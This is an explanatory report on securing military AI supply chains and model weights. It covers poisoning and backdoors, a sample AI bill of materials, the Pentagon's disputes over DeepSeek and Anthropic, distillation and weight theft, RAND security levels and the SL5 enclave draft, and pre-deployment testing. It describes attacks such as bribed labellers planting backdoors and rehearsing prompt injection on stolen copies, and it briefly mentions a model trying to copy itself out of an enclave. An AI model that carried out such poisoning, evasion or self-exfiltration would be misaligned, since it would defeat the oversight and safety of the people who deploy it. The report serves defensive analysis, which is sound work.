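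Allied cyber agencies, including those of Australia, Britain, Japan and the United States, jointly advise organisations to test outside data on an isolated machine before moving it to their own systems. They also recommend a register of approved model versions and contracts that give the buyer audit rights, limit what the supplier may do with the buyer's data and require continuity of service. This advice suits a large customer better than a small one. An armed force can refuse to pay a labelling firm that will not name its subcontractors, but it has no such leverage over someone who releases a model online for free.

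### Seven components of AI data

A buyer that asks only about training data will overlook other ways in. Writing for the Atlantic Council, Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, lists seven components that need protection:

- training data
- testing data
- the model as a whole
- the model's architecture, meaning the layout through which data flow
- the model weights
- application programming interfaces (APIs), through which other programs send a model questions and receive its answers
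- software development kits (SDKs), ready-made code that connects an app to a model

APIs and SDKs are software rather than data, but Sherman includes them because data pass through them. He argues that policymakers in Washington focused first on the quantity of training data and then on model weights, which risks leaving the other components exposed. For example, an attacker who removes the difficult images from the drone's test set can help a bad model pass without touching the model or its training data.

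Existing security measures, such as encryption and access controls, deal with many of the risks Sherman lists, but he finds that they do not adequately protect against poisoned training data or backdoors.

Sherman proposes addressing both old and new risks through "Know Your Supplier", a version of the checks banks make on their customers. If a university website offers a set of test images, for example, the buyer should ask whether the university made them, whether outsiders can upload files and who checks the uploads. These questions are more likely to expose careless suppliers than dishonest ones, who can lie. The list leaves out chips, cloud computing and AI agents, so it covers only part of what the drone's owner needs to record.

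### A sample AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials is a list of the datasets, models, software and suppliers that went into an AI system. This invented example covers the drone's recognition model.

| No. | Item | Supplier and version | Made from | Check on the file | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Processor board | Firm A, firmware 4.2 | Chip from Firm B | Signed firmware | Firm B's own suppliers |
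| 2 | Pre-trained model | University C, version 2.1 | 1.2 million public photographs | Signed by C | No recorded source for 8% of the photographs |
| 3 | Training images | Own flights (38,000); public collection D (12,000) | – | One hash per image | Some vehicles may be decoys |
| 4 | Labels | Firm E and one subcontractor | Item 3 | Signed on delivery | Subcontractor's staff not named |
| 5 | Training software | Open-source toolkit and 143 packages | – | Fixed versions, one hash each | 11 packages have no active maintainer |
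| 6 | Full-size model | Drone maker, version 3.0 | Items 2–5, on Firm F's cloud | Signed by maker | Backdoor scan inconclusive |
| 7 | Compressed model | Drone maker, version 3.0-small | Item 6 | New signature | Fewer tests than item 6 |
| 8 | Test images | Armed force's laboratory | Separate flights | Kept from all suppliers | None of the enemy's newest vehicle |

The "made from" column is the most useful one after an attack. If investigators find that someone at Firm E took bribes, they can trace the bad labels from item 4 to items 6 and 7, and then to every drone that carries the compressed model. Without the list, they might have to question each contractor while the drones stay grounded or keep flying with a suspect model.

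Plexal and GCSCC recommend these lists as a defence against backdoors and poisoned models. A list can help an owner trace a backdoor, but it cannot detect one, and suppliers write most of the entries. An entry that records a gap may be more informative than a blank one, which could mean either that there is no problem or that nobody looked. The owner must also update the list whenever the model changes and protect it from theft, since an enemy could use it to choose which supplier to attack.

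### What a signature proves

The hashes in the list reveal whether a file has changed, but an attacker who can replace both the file and its published hash can hide the change. A digital signature prevents this by tying the hash to a secret that only the supplier should hold:

> Supplier: h = H(file), then s = Sign(private key, h)
>
> Buyer: h′ = H(received file), then accept if Verify(public key, h′, s) is true

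The function H computes the file's hash, h. The supplier uses a private key to compute the signature, s, and sends s with the file. The buyer computes a new hash, h′, from the received file and uses the supplier's public key, which anyone may have, to check h′ against s. The widely used function SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash as the first.

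A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since someone with the private key signed it, but the file may already have been faulty by then. If the drone's maker unknowingly trains a model on 200 mislabelled tanks and then signs it, the signature will be valid on every aircraft. In 2020, intruders put malicious code into an update from the software company SolarWinds before the company signed it. Customers, many of them governments and large corporations, installed the update with its genuine SolarWinds signature.

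Compressing a model to run on a drone changes its file, so the signature on the full-size version does not cover the compressed one. The maker needs to sign the compressed file separately. A buyer with the full-size model can check that file by repeating the compression and comparing the hashes, provided the process gives the same result each time. An attacker can also reinstall an old model that the maker signed before anyone knew of its weakness, so the drone should check the version number as well as the signature. Requiring a second signature from the armed force's own laboratory, added only after testing, would give somewhat more assurance, but only against problems the tests can detect.

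### The ban on DeepSeek

The US Congress has banned one group of suppliers from Pentagon systems. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* (AGORA) gave the Pentagon 30 days from enactment to require the removal of AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems and devices. The ban also covers High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, and any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20% stake. Contractors may not use this AI on Pentagon contracts, although the section does not stop them from using it in unrelated work.

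The rule for other foreign suppliers is much weaker. The law's wider group of "covered" AI companies includes firms based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, firms under the unmitigated control of those countries, and firms on certain US government lists. For this group, the Secretary of Defense only had to consider issuing guidance to remove AI that he finds a risk to national security. Contractors face a ban only if he issues that guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises section 1532 as a ban on AI from all four countries, which goes further than the text.

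The Secretary can waive the bans case by case for scientific research, for testing and other analysis that national security requires, for counterterrorism and other military operations, and for "mission critical functions". He must then take the steps he considers necessary to reduce the risk. The testing waiver is easy to justify, because US forces need to study models that an enemy may use. The waiver for "mission critical functions" could cover almost any system that a commander calls essential.

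Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is a covered AI company under section 1532 because the Pentagon lists it as a Chinese military company, but the section does not ban it outright. The Pentagon's *Class Deviation* (2026), a July revision of its purchasing rules, temporarily lifted a lobbying restriction on Alibaba after a court order but kept treating it as a Chinese military company for all other purposes. A separate rule stops the Pentagon from signing contracts with Chinese military companies, but a contractor can download Qwen's weights without signing a contract with Alibaba.

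### Tracing a model's parents

A ban on a developer is hard to apply once other companies have built on its models. *Models Don't Have Passports*, published by the networking company Cisco, calls this "provenance entanglement". Some models in the Nemotron family, from the American chip company Nvidia, started from Qwen weights, while others started from Nvidia's own weights or those of Meta's Llama. Public documents record these origins, so Nemotron is a useful test of whether investigators could identify a model's parent when the publisher does not disclose it.

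The Cisco paper compares two methods for checking whether one model was derived from another. The first compares the models' weights, because fine-tuning usually leaves many of the parent's numerical patterns in place. The second compares their behaviour. Comparing weights can miss a model made by distillation, which may have started from weights unrelated to the original's. Comparing behaviour may reveal that connection, but two models can also behave alike because they learned from the same public text. A match is therefore a reason to question the supplier, but failing to find one does not rule out a connection.

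The law also leaves unclear how far a ban extends to models derived from a banned one. Section 1532 covers "successor" AI developed by DeepSeek, and the law firm Freshfields expects difficult questions about how broadly to interpret that word. In January 2025 DeepSeek released models made by training Llama on answers from its own R1 model. The ban covers these models because DeepSeek developed them, even though their original weights were American. If an American company trained Llama on R1's answers, it would be unclear whether the resulting model counted as DeepSeek's AI.

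Enforcement is also difficult. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that a company can run downloaded weights on a private network, where regulators are unlikely to notice. An article in War on the Rocks proposes that the US Commerce Department require model repositories to document provenance and scan for known signs of poisoning. Better records would help honest contractors certify their products. The scans would catch copies of known attacks, but a state that wanted to plant a backdoor would have good reason to design a new one that the scans might miss.

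A developer's nationality is also a rough guide to whether its model is safe. The ban keeps out developers that a rival government might compel to help it, a risk that no technical test can rule out. But a hostile worker can poison an American model, and a trustworthy American supplier can still disagree with the Pentagon about what its model should be used for.

### The dispute with Anthropic

A disagreement over terms of use led the Pentagon to remove the Claude models from its systems in 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic’s AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions but argues that a few uses could undermine democratic values or exceed what the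 technology can reliably do. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, replied that the department should not have to call Amodei for permission to shoot down a drone swarm. The Pentagon also argued that the law already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic.

When talks failed in late February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that a 6 March memo gave commanders and contractors 180 days to remove Claude from Pentagon systems and contract work. Exemptions were possible only for critical activities with no viable alternative.

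The Pentagon had made itself dependent on Anthropic, whose models were then the only ones on its classified systems. US forces were using them in the war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) that it would take more than a month even to begin moving those operations to another model. A bankruptcy, a cyberattack on the supplier or a sudden price rise could have caused the same problem without any dispute over ethics.

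The removal also extended to contractors. On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its suppliers to report any use of Anthropic products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September, according to Breaking Defense (2026). This was almost a month before the department-wide deadline at the time. A contractor could find such products by searching a complete bill of materials, but without one it would have to ask its software suppliers whether any of their products called Claude in the background.

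### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the courts reached opposite results on them. Section 3252 of the US military code defines supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the designation under this law was illegal. She called it "unlawful retaliation" and did not find a meaningful threat to national security in the company's products (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order blocked the wider blacklist but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

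The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under FASCSA by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic may have noble intentions but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would add more and block work the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted under the contract. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she did not think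 the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The appeals decision did not overturn Judge Lin's ruling. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* therefore advises defence contractors to treat the FASCSA order as binding. A spokesperson said in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* that the Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products.

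Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

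### Does the power fit a dispute over terms?

The majority's reasoning makes some sense from an engineer's point of view. If a model refuses a lawful task during an operation, the commander loses the service whether the supplier is hostile or principled. A supplier that controls updates can also change a model's behaviour after the buyer depends on it. The Pentagon can legitimately want to know beforehand which tasks a model will refuse, and to avoid a supplier whose limits do not suit the mission.

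A disclosed restriction calls for different remedies from a hidden backdoor. The buyer can read the restriction before signing, test the model on the affected tasks and buy a different product. It can also keep using an approved version and refuse updates, which would prevent new restrictions but not remove those already in the weights. The Pentagon's rule for section 3252 allows it to exclude a supplier only when less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Ending the contract was a less intrusive measure, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition.

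Former officials have made a similar case. In Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), a group including former CIA director Michael Hayden calls it a "category error" to use a tool meant to counter foreign infiltration against an American company. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court brief by 17 former officials, who point out that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he issued the formal determination. They also warn that AI companies will be less willing to build in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. This is a prediction, but the incentive is plain, and it could also make suppliers less open about the limits of their models.

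FASCSA's wording may be broad enough for the designation, as two of the three judges held, but the power is poorly suited to this dispute. A contractor that learns a product is a supply chain risk needs to know whether to search its network for tampering or simply change supplier, and it cannot tell when the same label covers both sabotage and a disagreement over terms. The Pentagon could address such disagreements earlier by specifying in each contract which tasks the model must perform, how much notice the supplier must give of changes and how long it must keep the service running after a dispute. It would also need a second model, already tested and approved on the same classified network, to avoid depending on the first supplier during a dispute.

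## Theft of models and of the secrets they contain

A second approved model makes the Pentagon less dependent on one supplier, but it also gives an enemy another model to steal. An enemy can copy the model weights, copy the model's abilities by distillation, recover training data from the model, or learn the research methods behind it. A laboratory that prevents one of these losses can still suffer the others. The table's entries are partly inferred from how each kind of theft works.

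| Loss | Access needed | Military consequence | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | The model file, or a device that holds it | The enemy can run, alter and study the exact model | Few copies, and strict limits on who and what can read them |
| Abilities copied by distillation | An account and many answers | A rival gains similar abilities cheaply, without the original's safeguards | Detecting and limiting bulk queries |
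| Recovered training data | Queries, or the weights | Exposure of secret reports or images, and of gaps in them | Keeping secrets out of the training data |
| Leaked research methods | A conversation, document, screen or piece of code | The enemy builds better models of its own | Dividing knowledge among staff |

### Weights and distillation

Theft of a model's weights is the most complete loss. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The developer can't monitor or recall the stolen copy. By early 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

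Distillation requires only an account with access to the model. The copier collects the model's answers and, where possible, its written reasoning, then trains another model on them. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the quality of the copy depends partly on how many answers the copier collects and how much computing power it has for training. The copy may lack the original's safety measures.

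On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. At RAND's figure for running costs, a billion tokens would cost about $5,000 in computing. Customers pay more, and costs differ for newer models, but this is still a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

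The NSA text in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* links these advances to China's military and cyberattack capabilities but names no weapon or unit that uses a distilled model. Just Security points to military-civil fusion, China's policy of moving civilian technology into its armed forces, as the likely route. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in April that distilled copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

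ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes how the companies spread their requests across cloud platforms and resellers to avoid detection. The agencies therefore want AI companies to share information about suspicious accounts. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, but this poses a risk to military customers. An intelligence agency that runs thousands of documents a day through a model may look like a copier and could receive worse answers without knowing it.

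### Training data and research methods

An attacker can recover training data without the weights. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character* describes how a user, Richard Weiss, used several copies of Claude 4.5 Opus together to reconstruct a long internal document. Anthropic confirmed that it had trained the model on this document and that his version was largely accurate. The company had presumably emphasised the document in training, so a secret report that appeared only once in the training data would probably be harder to recover.

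Differential privacy puts a measurable limit on such leaks. The developer adds random noise during training so that no single item has much influence on the finished model. For any two training sets, D and D′, that differ by one item, and any group of possible models, S:

> P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, adding one photograph can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. But if a secret vehicle appears in 50 photographs, the probability could rise by a factor of about 148 (e^5), which is almost no protection. Adding more noise would help but would make the model less accurate, especially on vehicles with few photographs. Keeping the most secret items out of the training data is safer.

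Research methods are harder to contain because people carry them in their heads. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways in which methods can leak. The experts consulted for the report considered human routes, such as casual conversations and conference talks, highly feasible for every class of attacker. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who obtained two years' worth of methods would need only an eighth of the computing to reach the same performance. The report's main remedy is to divide knowledge so that few people know a whole method, but this makes it harder for researchers to work together.

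Some methods have direct military value. In December 2026 the NSA warned that discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though US officials said the danger was not immediate or widespread. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that thieves might steal any code-breaking methods the companies find. Such a method could fit in a short document, so guarding the model weights would not protect it.

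### Rehearsing deception on a copy

A stolen recognition model also helps an enemy hide from it. Full knowledge of the model made attacks only modestly stronger in RAND's test on small images, so the larger benefit is knowing in advance whether an attack will work. The thermal pattern that Chen and colleagues tested worked far better against one detector than another, and an enemy with a copy of the detector would know which result to expect.

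An enemy with a stolen copy of a drone's detection model could film its own painted vehicles from the drone's usual height, run the footage through the copy and keep only the paint patterns that prevent detection. It might also find that the model misses tanks in snow or from a certain angle, and could then avoid detection without a pattern. The model's owner would get no warning, because the copy runs on the enemy's computers.

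An attacker who steals a language model can likewise practise prompt injection on it without limit. In earlier tests, attackers who could adapt defeated most of the defences. A distilled copy is less useful for practice because it may not share the original's weaknesses.

### RAND's five security levels

The common scale for protecting model weights comes from the 2024 RAND report. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 organised criminals and insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by leading state cyber services, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The report covers 38 attack routes, from simple trickery to military seizure. For example, it estimates that an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software around a model, while the most capable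 state has more than an 80% chance. Because the report draws heavily on interviews with 32 experts, such figures are closer to informed judgements than to measured success rates.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out level 3 as 262 controls that a company could introduce within six to 12 months. In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below this level. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. However, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) notes that Anthropic had itself acknowledged in August that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and that no leading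 developer had reached the necessary level.

### Break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI supplies models to the Pentagon, as Anthropic did until the 2026 dispute. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) describes two intrusions by security researchers. In July, three researchers from Hacktron AI began with a malicious image on OpenAI's public developer forum and reached its internal code repository in less than 72 hours. They spent under $3,000 on AI tools, and OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward.

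In October the security start-up Cathedral entered Anthropic's systems in under 12 hours through third-party sales and personnel software. It reached salaries, meeting transcripts and internal messages about the most advanced models. Anthropic said that nobody reached its model weights, its source code or customers' conversations with Claude, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. Cathedral sells security services to the US government, so it benefits from an alarming report. The same month, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in an executive meeting room.

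Infobae concludes that nobody got near a model, which appears to be true of the weights, but research methods can also leak through code, internal messages and executive meetings. These incidents therefore give little reassurance that methods are secure, although nobody has shown that a rival obtained any. They also provide little evidence about copies of models on classified military networks, which are separate from the companies' office systems.

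In April 2026 a small group gained access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking abilities. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that a contractor's employee guessed the model's online location, partly from information exposed in a breach at another company, Mercor. The group did not copy the model and reportedly used it only for simple tasks. The Sociable's *Unauthorized access to Anthropic’s Mythos model raises AI security concerns* reports that Anthropic found no evidence of a breach of its own systems. People who can query a restricted model can also collect its answers for distillation.

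The public record may omit more serious thefts. TIME's *Exclusive Report* describes a 2025 study by the consultancy Gladstone AI, whose authors had learned of an attack on a leading US company's AI data centre in which intruders stole intellectual property. The account does not name the company or specify what was stolen. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* notes that the Financial Times report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

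### The draft standard for level 5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) sets out what level 5 would require. This first draft, dated March 2026, comes from a non-profit task force that includes engineers from leading laboratories. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, so that laboratories can reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029 if they choose to.

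The protected model would stay on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights would be kept in "weight enclaves", each confined to a single building. The enclaves' computers would run only code that staff had tested and signed. Staff would work in shielded rooms that normally have no windows and never contain wireless devices. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times, and two people would have to approve sensitive operations on the weights.

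Hardware would also limit how fast data can leave an enclave, in case every other barrier fails:

> time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ maximum outbound rate

If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits) and outgoing data is limited to 1 megabit per second, copying the weights out would take about 185 days. The same connection could still carry some 30,000 tokens of answers a second. A thief who first rounded each weight from 16 bits to 4 would need only about 46 days. The limit does not protect small secrets. A thief could send out a 25-megabyte drone model in a little over three minutes, and a short description of a research method in under a second. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the measure works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave.

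These rules would slow research. Engineers could not write and run code interactively where the weights are stored, because every change would first have to be tested and signed. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, since large transfers between enclaves would have to be moved on encrypted drives. As a speculative alternative, the draft suggests that sites could exchange training updates on such drives once a day. A company also could not sell online access to a model from a network with no outside connection. RAND concluded in 2024 that protecting internet-connected models against the most capable attackers was not feasible. Smaller security improvements also take time. ynet reports that Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work.

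Isolation would be less of a change for an armed force, which already keeps classified networks apart and vets their users. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. They also leave open whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a hostile state, and whether suitable AI chips will be available in time. They consider today's tools for screening incoming data for poisoning and hidden instructions insufficient against sophisticated attackers. The draft includes no specific measures against an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the enclave, though many of the same barriers would apply.

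### A model on a captured drone

Most of these defences depend on the owner controlling the building where the model is kept. At a data centre, guards can stop an intruder and staff can cut a suspicious connection. But an enemy who recovers a reconnaissance drone can work on it in a laboratory for months, and a limit on network speed does nothing to stop them reading the storage chip directly.

Encrypting the stored weights protects them while the drone is switched off, as long as the key is not stored with them. The crew could load the key before take-off into memory that loses its contents when the power fails. But if the computer restarted in flight, it could no longer decrypt its recognition model, and a drone that landed intact with its battery connected would still hold the key.

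Secure hardware keeps the key inside a protected chip, which decrypts the weights only for authorised software. The processor still has to work on unencrypted numbers, so Thiergart and colleagues identify its computing cores as an attractive target. They note that the security claims for commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks. If the drone still works, enemy engineers may not have to open the chip. They can show the drone pictures, record the labels and use them to design camouflage or train a substitute. An authorisation that expires after each mission would limit this, but if the drone had to renew it over a jammed radio link, the model might shut down when the unit needed it.

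With tamper response, sensors detect that someone is opening the case and the device erases its secrets. If the model's weights are stored encrypted, the device can erase just the short key, which is much faster than overwriting the whole model and leaves only encrypted weights behind. The trigger is difficult to set because a sensor sensitive enough to detect careful drilling may also react to a hard landing or a mechanic's mistake. The sensors also need power, and an enemy who captures several drones can learn from failed attempts to open them.

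The owner can reduce the loss by giving each drone only a small model for its mission. A drone that searches for artillery doesn't need to recognise ships or carry the data centre's full-size model. However, the small model may fail to recognise something unexpected. It is also still worth stealing, because a pattern that defeats it may work against related models.

None of these measures can keep a model secret indefinitely once the enemy has the hardware, but they can give the owner time to replace the model. The replacement should be trained on new images as well as the old ones, because a model trained on the same data may have the same weaknesses. The Pentagon's approval process is slow, so a replacement might not be ready before the enemy extracts the old model.

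### The NSA's duty to issue guidance

Congress has ordered the NSA to help developers resist theft by states. The *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")*, enacted on 18 December 2025, requires the agency's director to identify weaknesses that expose advanced AI to theft or sabotage, parts of the supply chain that would help an adversary, and strategies for protecting systems, detecting attacks and recovering from them. The director must issue the guidance, but may do so in classified form and choose who receives it. The section sets no deadline for the guidance and does not require companies to follow it or to report thefts. A separate bill, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, would have required a first report on a similar "AI Security Playbook" within 90 days.

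No comprehensive public guidance under section 6601 appears to have been issued by early December 2026. NSA's public list, *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance*, includes no matching title from 22 July to 23 November. A classified version may exist. The agency has covered parts of the subject separately, including distillation in September and incident response during the training of advanced models in October. CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a March document on data, models, hardware and outside services, which overlaps with the supply-chain part of the law.

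Other agencies are working on the same problem. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres against foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). NIST then published a draft on data-centre security, which Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes as voluntary for companies but likely to influence procurement rules. A supplier can already use this draft, RAND's level 3 controls and the level 5 draft to plan its defences, but none of them contains the NSA's classified knowledge of how foreign services operate. That knowledge would be the strongest reason for the agency to share its own guidance with the companies that hold the weights.

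## Testing and approving systems before use

Every Pentagon system, whether or not it uses AI, needs an authorisation to operate before it runs. The official who signs it accepts whatever risk of poisoning, deception or theft remains in the system. That official relies mostly on evidence other people have gathered, so the reliability of the decision depends on the quality of their tests.

### The steps to an authorisation

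For the reconnaissance drone, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. The owner categorises the drone by estimating how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. Integrity would probably rate highest, because a wrong label could lead someone to fire on a bus.
2. The owner chooses security controls from a government catalogue. A control is a specific measure, such as logging every change to a file. The owner may adapt the standard set but has to record the changes in a security plan.
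3. Assessors check that the controls work, and technicians scan the software for known flaws. After they fix a serious flaw, data scientists retest the model in case the fix has affected it.
4. The authorising official reads the evidence and accepts or refuses the remaining risk. The official can also grant a conditional authorisation, with a written plan for closing the gaps.
5. The owner monitors the drone in service and reviews its controls at least once a year.

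According to the Pentagon's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), officials authorise the system that hosts an AI model rather than the model itself, which goes through a lighter check called Assess Only. The model's origin, training background, scan results and test results then go into the host system's file. Authorising officials are not responsible for how well a model performs, although under the guide they should consider performance figures in their decisions. A drone can therefore be authorised even if its recognition model is poor at identifying tanks in snow.

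The Pentagon is already replacing this process. In September 2025, two months after the guide appeared, it announced a five-phase Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct and criticised the old framework for relying on static checklists and manual work. Continuous, automated monitoring, which suits models that change often, is meant to replace occasional assessments. However, under the construct, systems reach initial operating capability in the build phase and undergo comprehensive stress testing in the next phase, so the first units to use a system may receive it before testers have finished.

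### A poisoned label in the Tailoring Guide

The Tailoring Guide adapts the general process to AI. It takes its threats from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. ATLAS draws on real attacks and on demonstrations by security researchers and red teams (groups that attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses). The guide groups the threats by stage (design and purchase, development, use, and monitoring) and lists security controls for each. Version 2, dated July 2025, added controls for the models themselves.

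The guide lists data poisoning in the development stage under threat 2.1.a, "model poisoning", which also covers tampering with the learning process. Its general advice is to secure the training environment and watch for unwanted changes during training, and it then lists controls. The table below applies five of them to the case of a bribed labeller who marks tanks as lorries. The second column is an inference.

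| Control | Effect on a bribed labeller |
|---|---|
| Personnel screening | May reveal debts or suspicious contacts, if it extends to the subcontractor's staff |
| Separation of duties | Stops one person from both labelling an image and approving the label |
| Integrity checks on files | Reveal changes after delivery, but not labels that were wrong on arrival |
| Records that tie each action to a person | Help investigators find the labeller's other work afterwards |
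| Developer testing | May reveal widespread errors, but will miss a backdoor if the trigger is absent |

Many of the other controls only keep unauthorised people away from the data, so they do little against a labeller, who has permission to change labels.

The development list has about 200 entries, of which 34 are general design principles. It shows whether each control applies to the host system, the model or both, but not which threat the control addresses. A small team therefore has to work out which entries matter for poisoning and which matter for other problems, such as a badly configured server.

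The guide offers less against evasion attacks. It lists "Evade model" as one of 23 threats in the use stage and gives the same general advice for all 23, covering configuration, identity checks, encryption, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. Little of this would help against a truck striped to fool the model, because its crew never has to access the network. The closest control is input validation, so a team would have to look elsewhere for technical measures that make a model harder to fool.

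The guide is also advisory. Users choose the controls they consider appropriate and feasible, though they still need an authorisation. The guide does not apply to systems already in operation, but it recommends that owners use it for upgrades where feasible and in annual reviews. An old model that nobody upgrades could therefore go without most of this guidance, even though enemies have had the most time to study it. The guide sets no pass mark and states that there is no single answer to how much evidence is enough.

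### What red teams and field tests can show

Standard (2021) reported, in slides on the history of the Pentagon's cyber testing, that red teams had succeeded against systems with an authorisation to operate, typically with low-level tactics. Testing during development had focused on getting the authorisation, mainly through scans for known flaws and standard security settings. These checks are useful, but they do not show what happens when someone attacks the whole system.

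A successful attack proves that a system has a weakness, but a failed attack proves much less, because a more skilled or patient opponent might succeed. The Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), acknowledged this problem in *Cyber Assessments* (2019). The report described a widening gap between the Pentagon's red teams and hostile states, and warned that unrepresentative tests could create a "false sense of confidence". In fiscal 2023, DOT&E and its partners, including red teams and national laboratories, stepped up work on test methods designed for AI.

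An operational test puts a system in the hands of ordinary troops in realistic conditions. It can reveal problems that a laboratory misses, such as glare on a screen or an operator who ignores warnings, but the number of trials limits what it can show about a model. If a model makes no errors in n independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below p:

> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

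After 60 correct sightings, p is about 5%, but this figure applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose the 60 sightings covered five types of vehicle at three distances in four kinds of weather, with one sighting per combination. For a single combination, such as tanks at long range in snow, n is 1 and p is 95%, which provides almost no evidence. To bring p below 5% for every combination, testers would need 59 correct sightings of each, or 3,540 in total.

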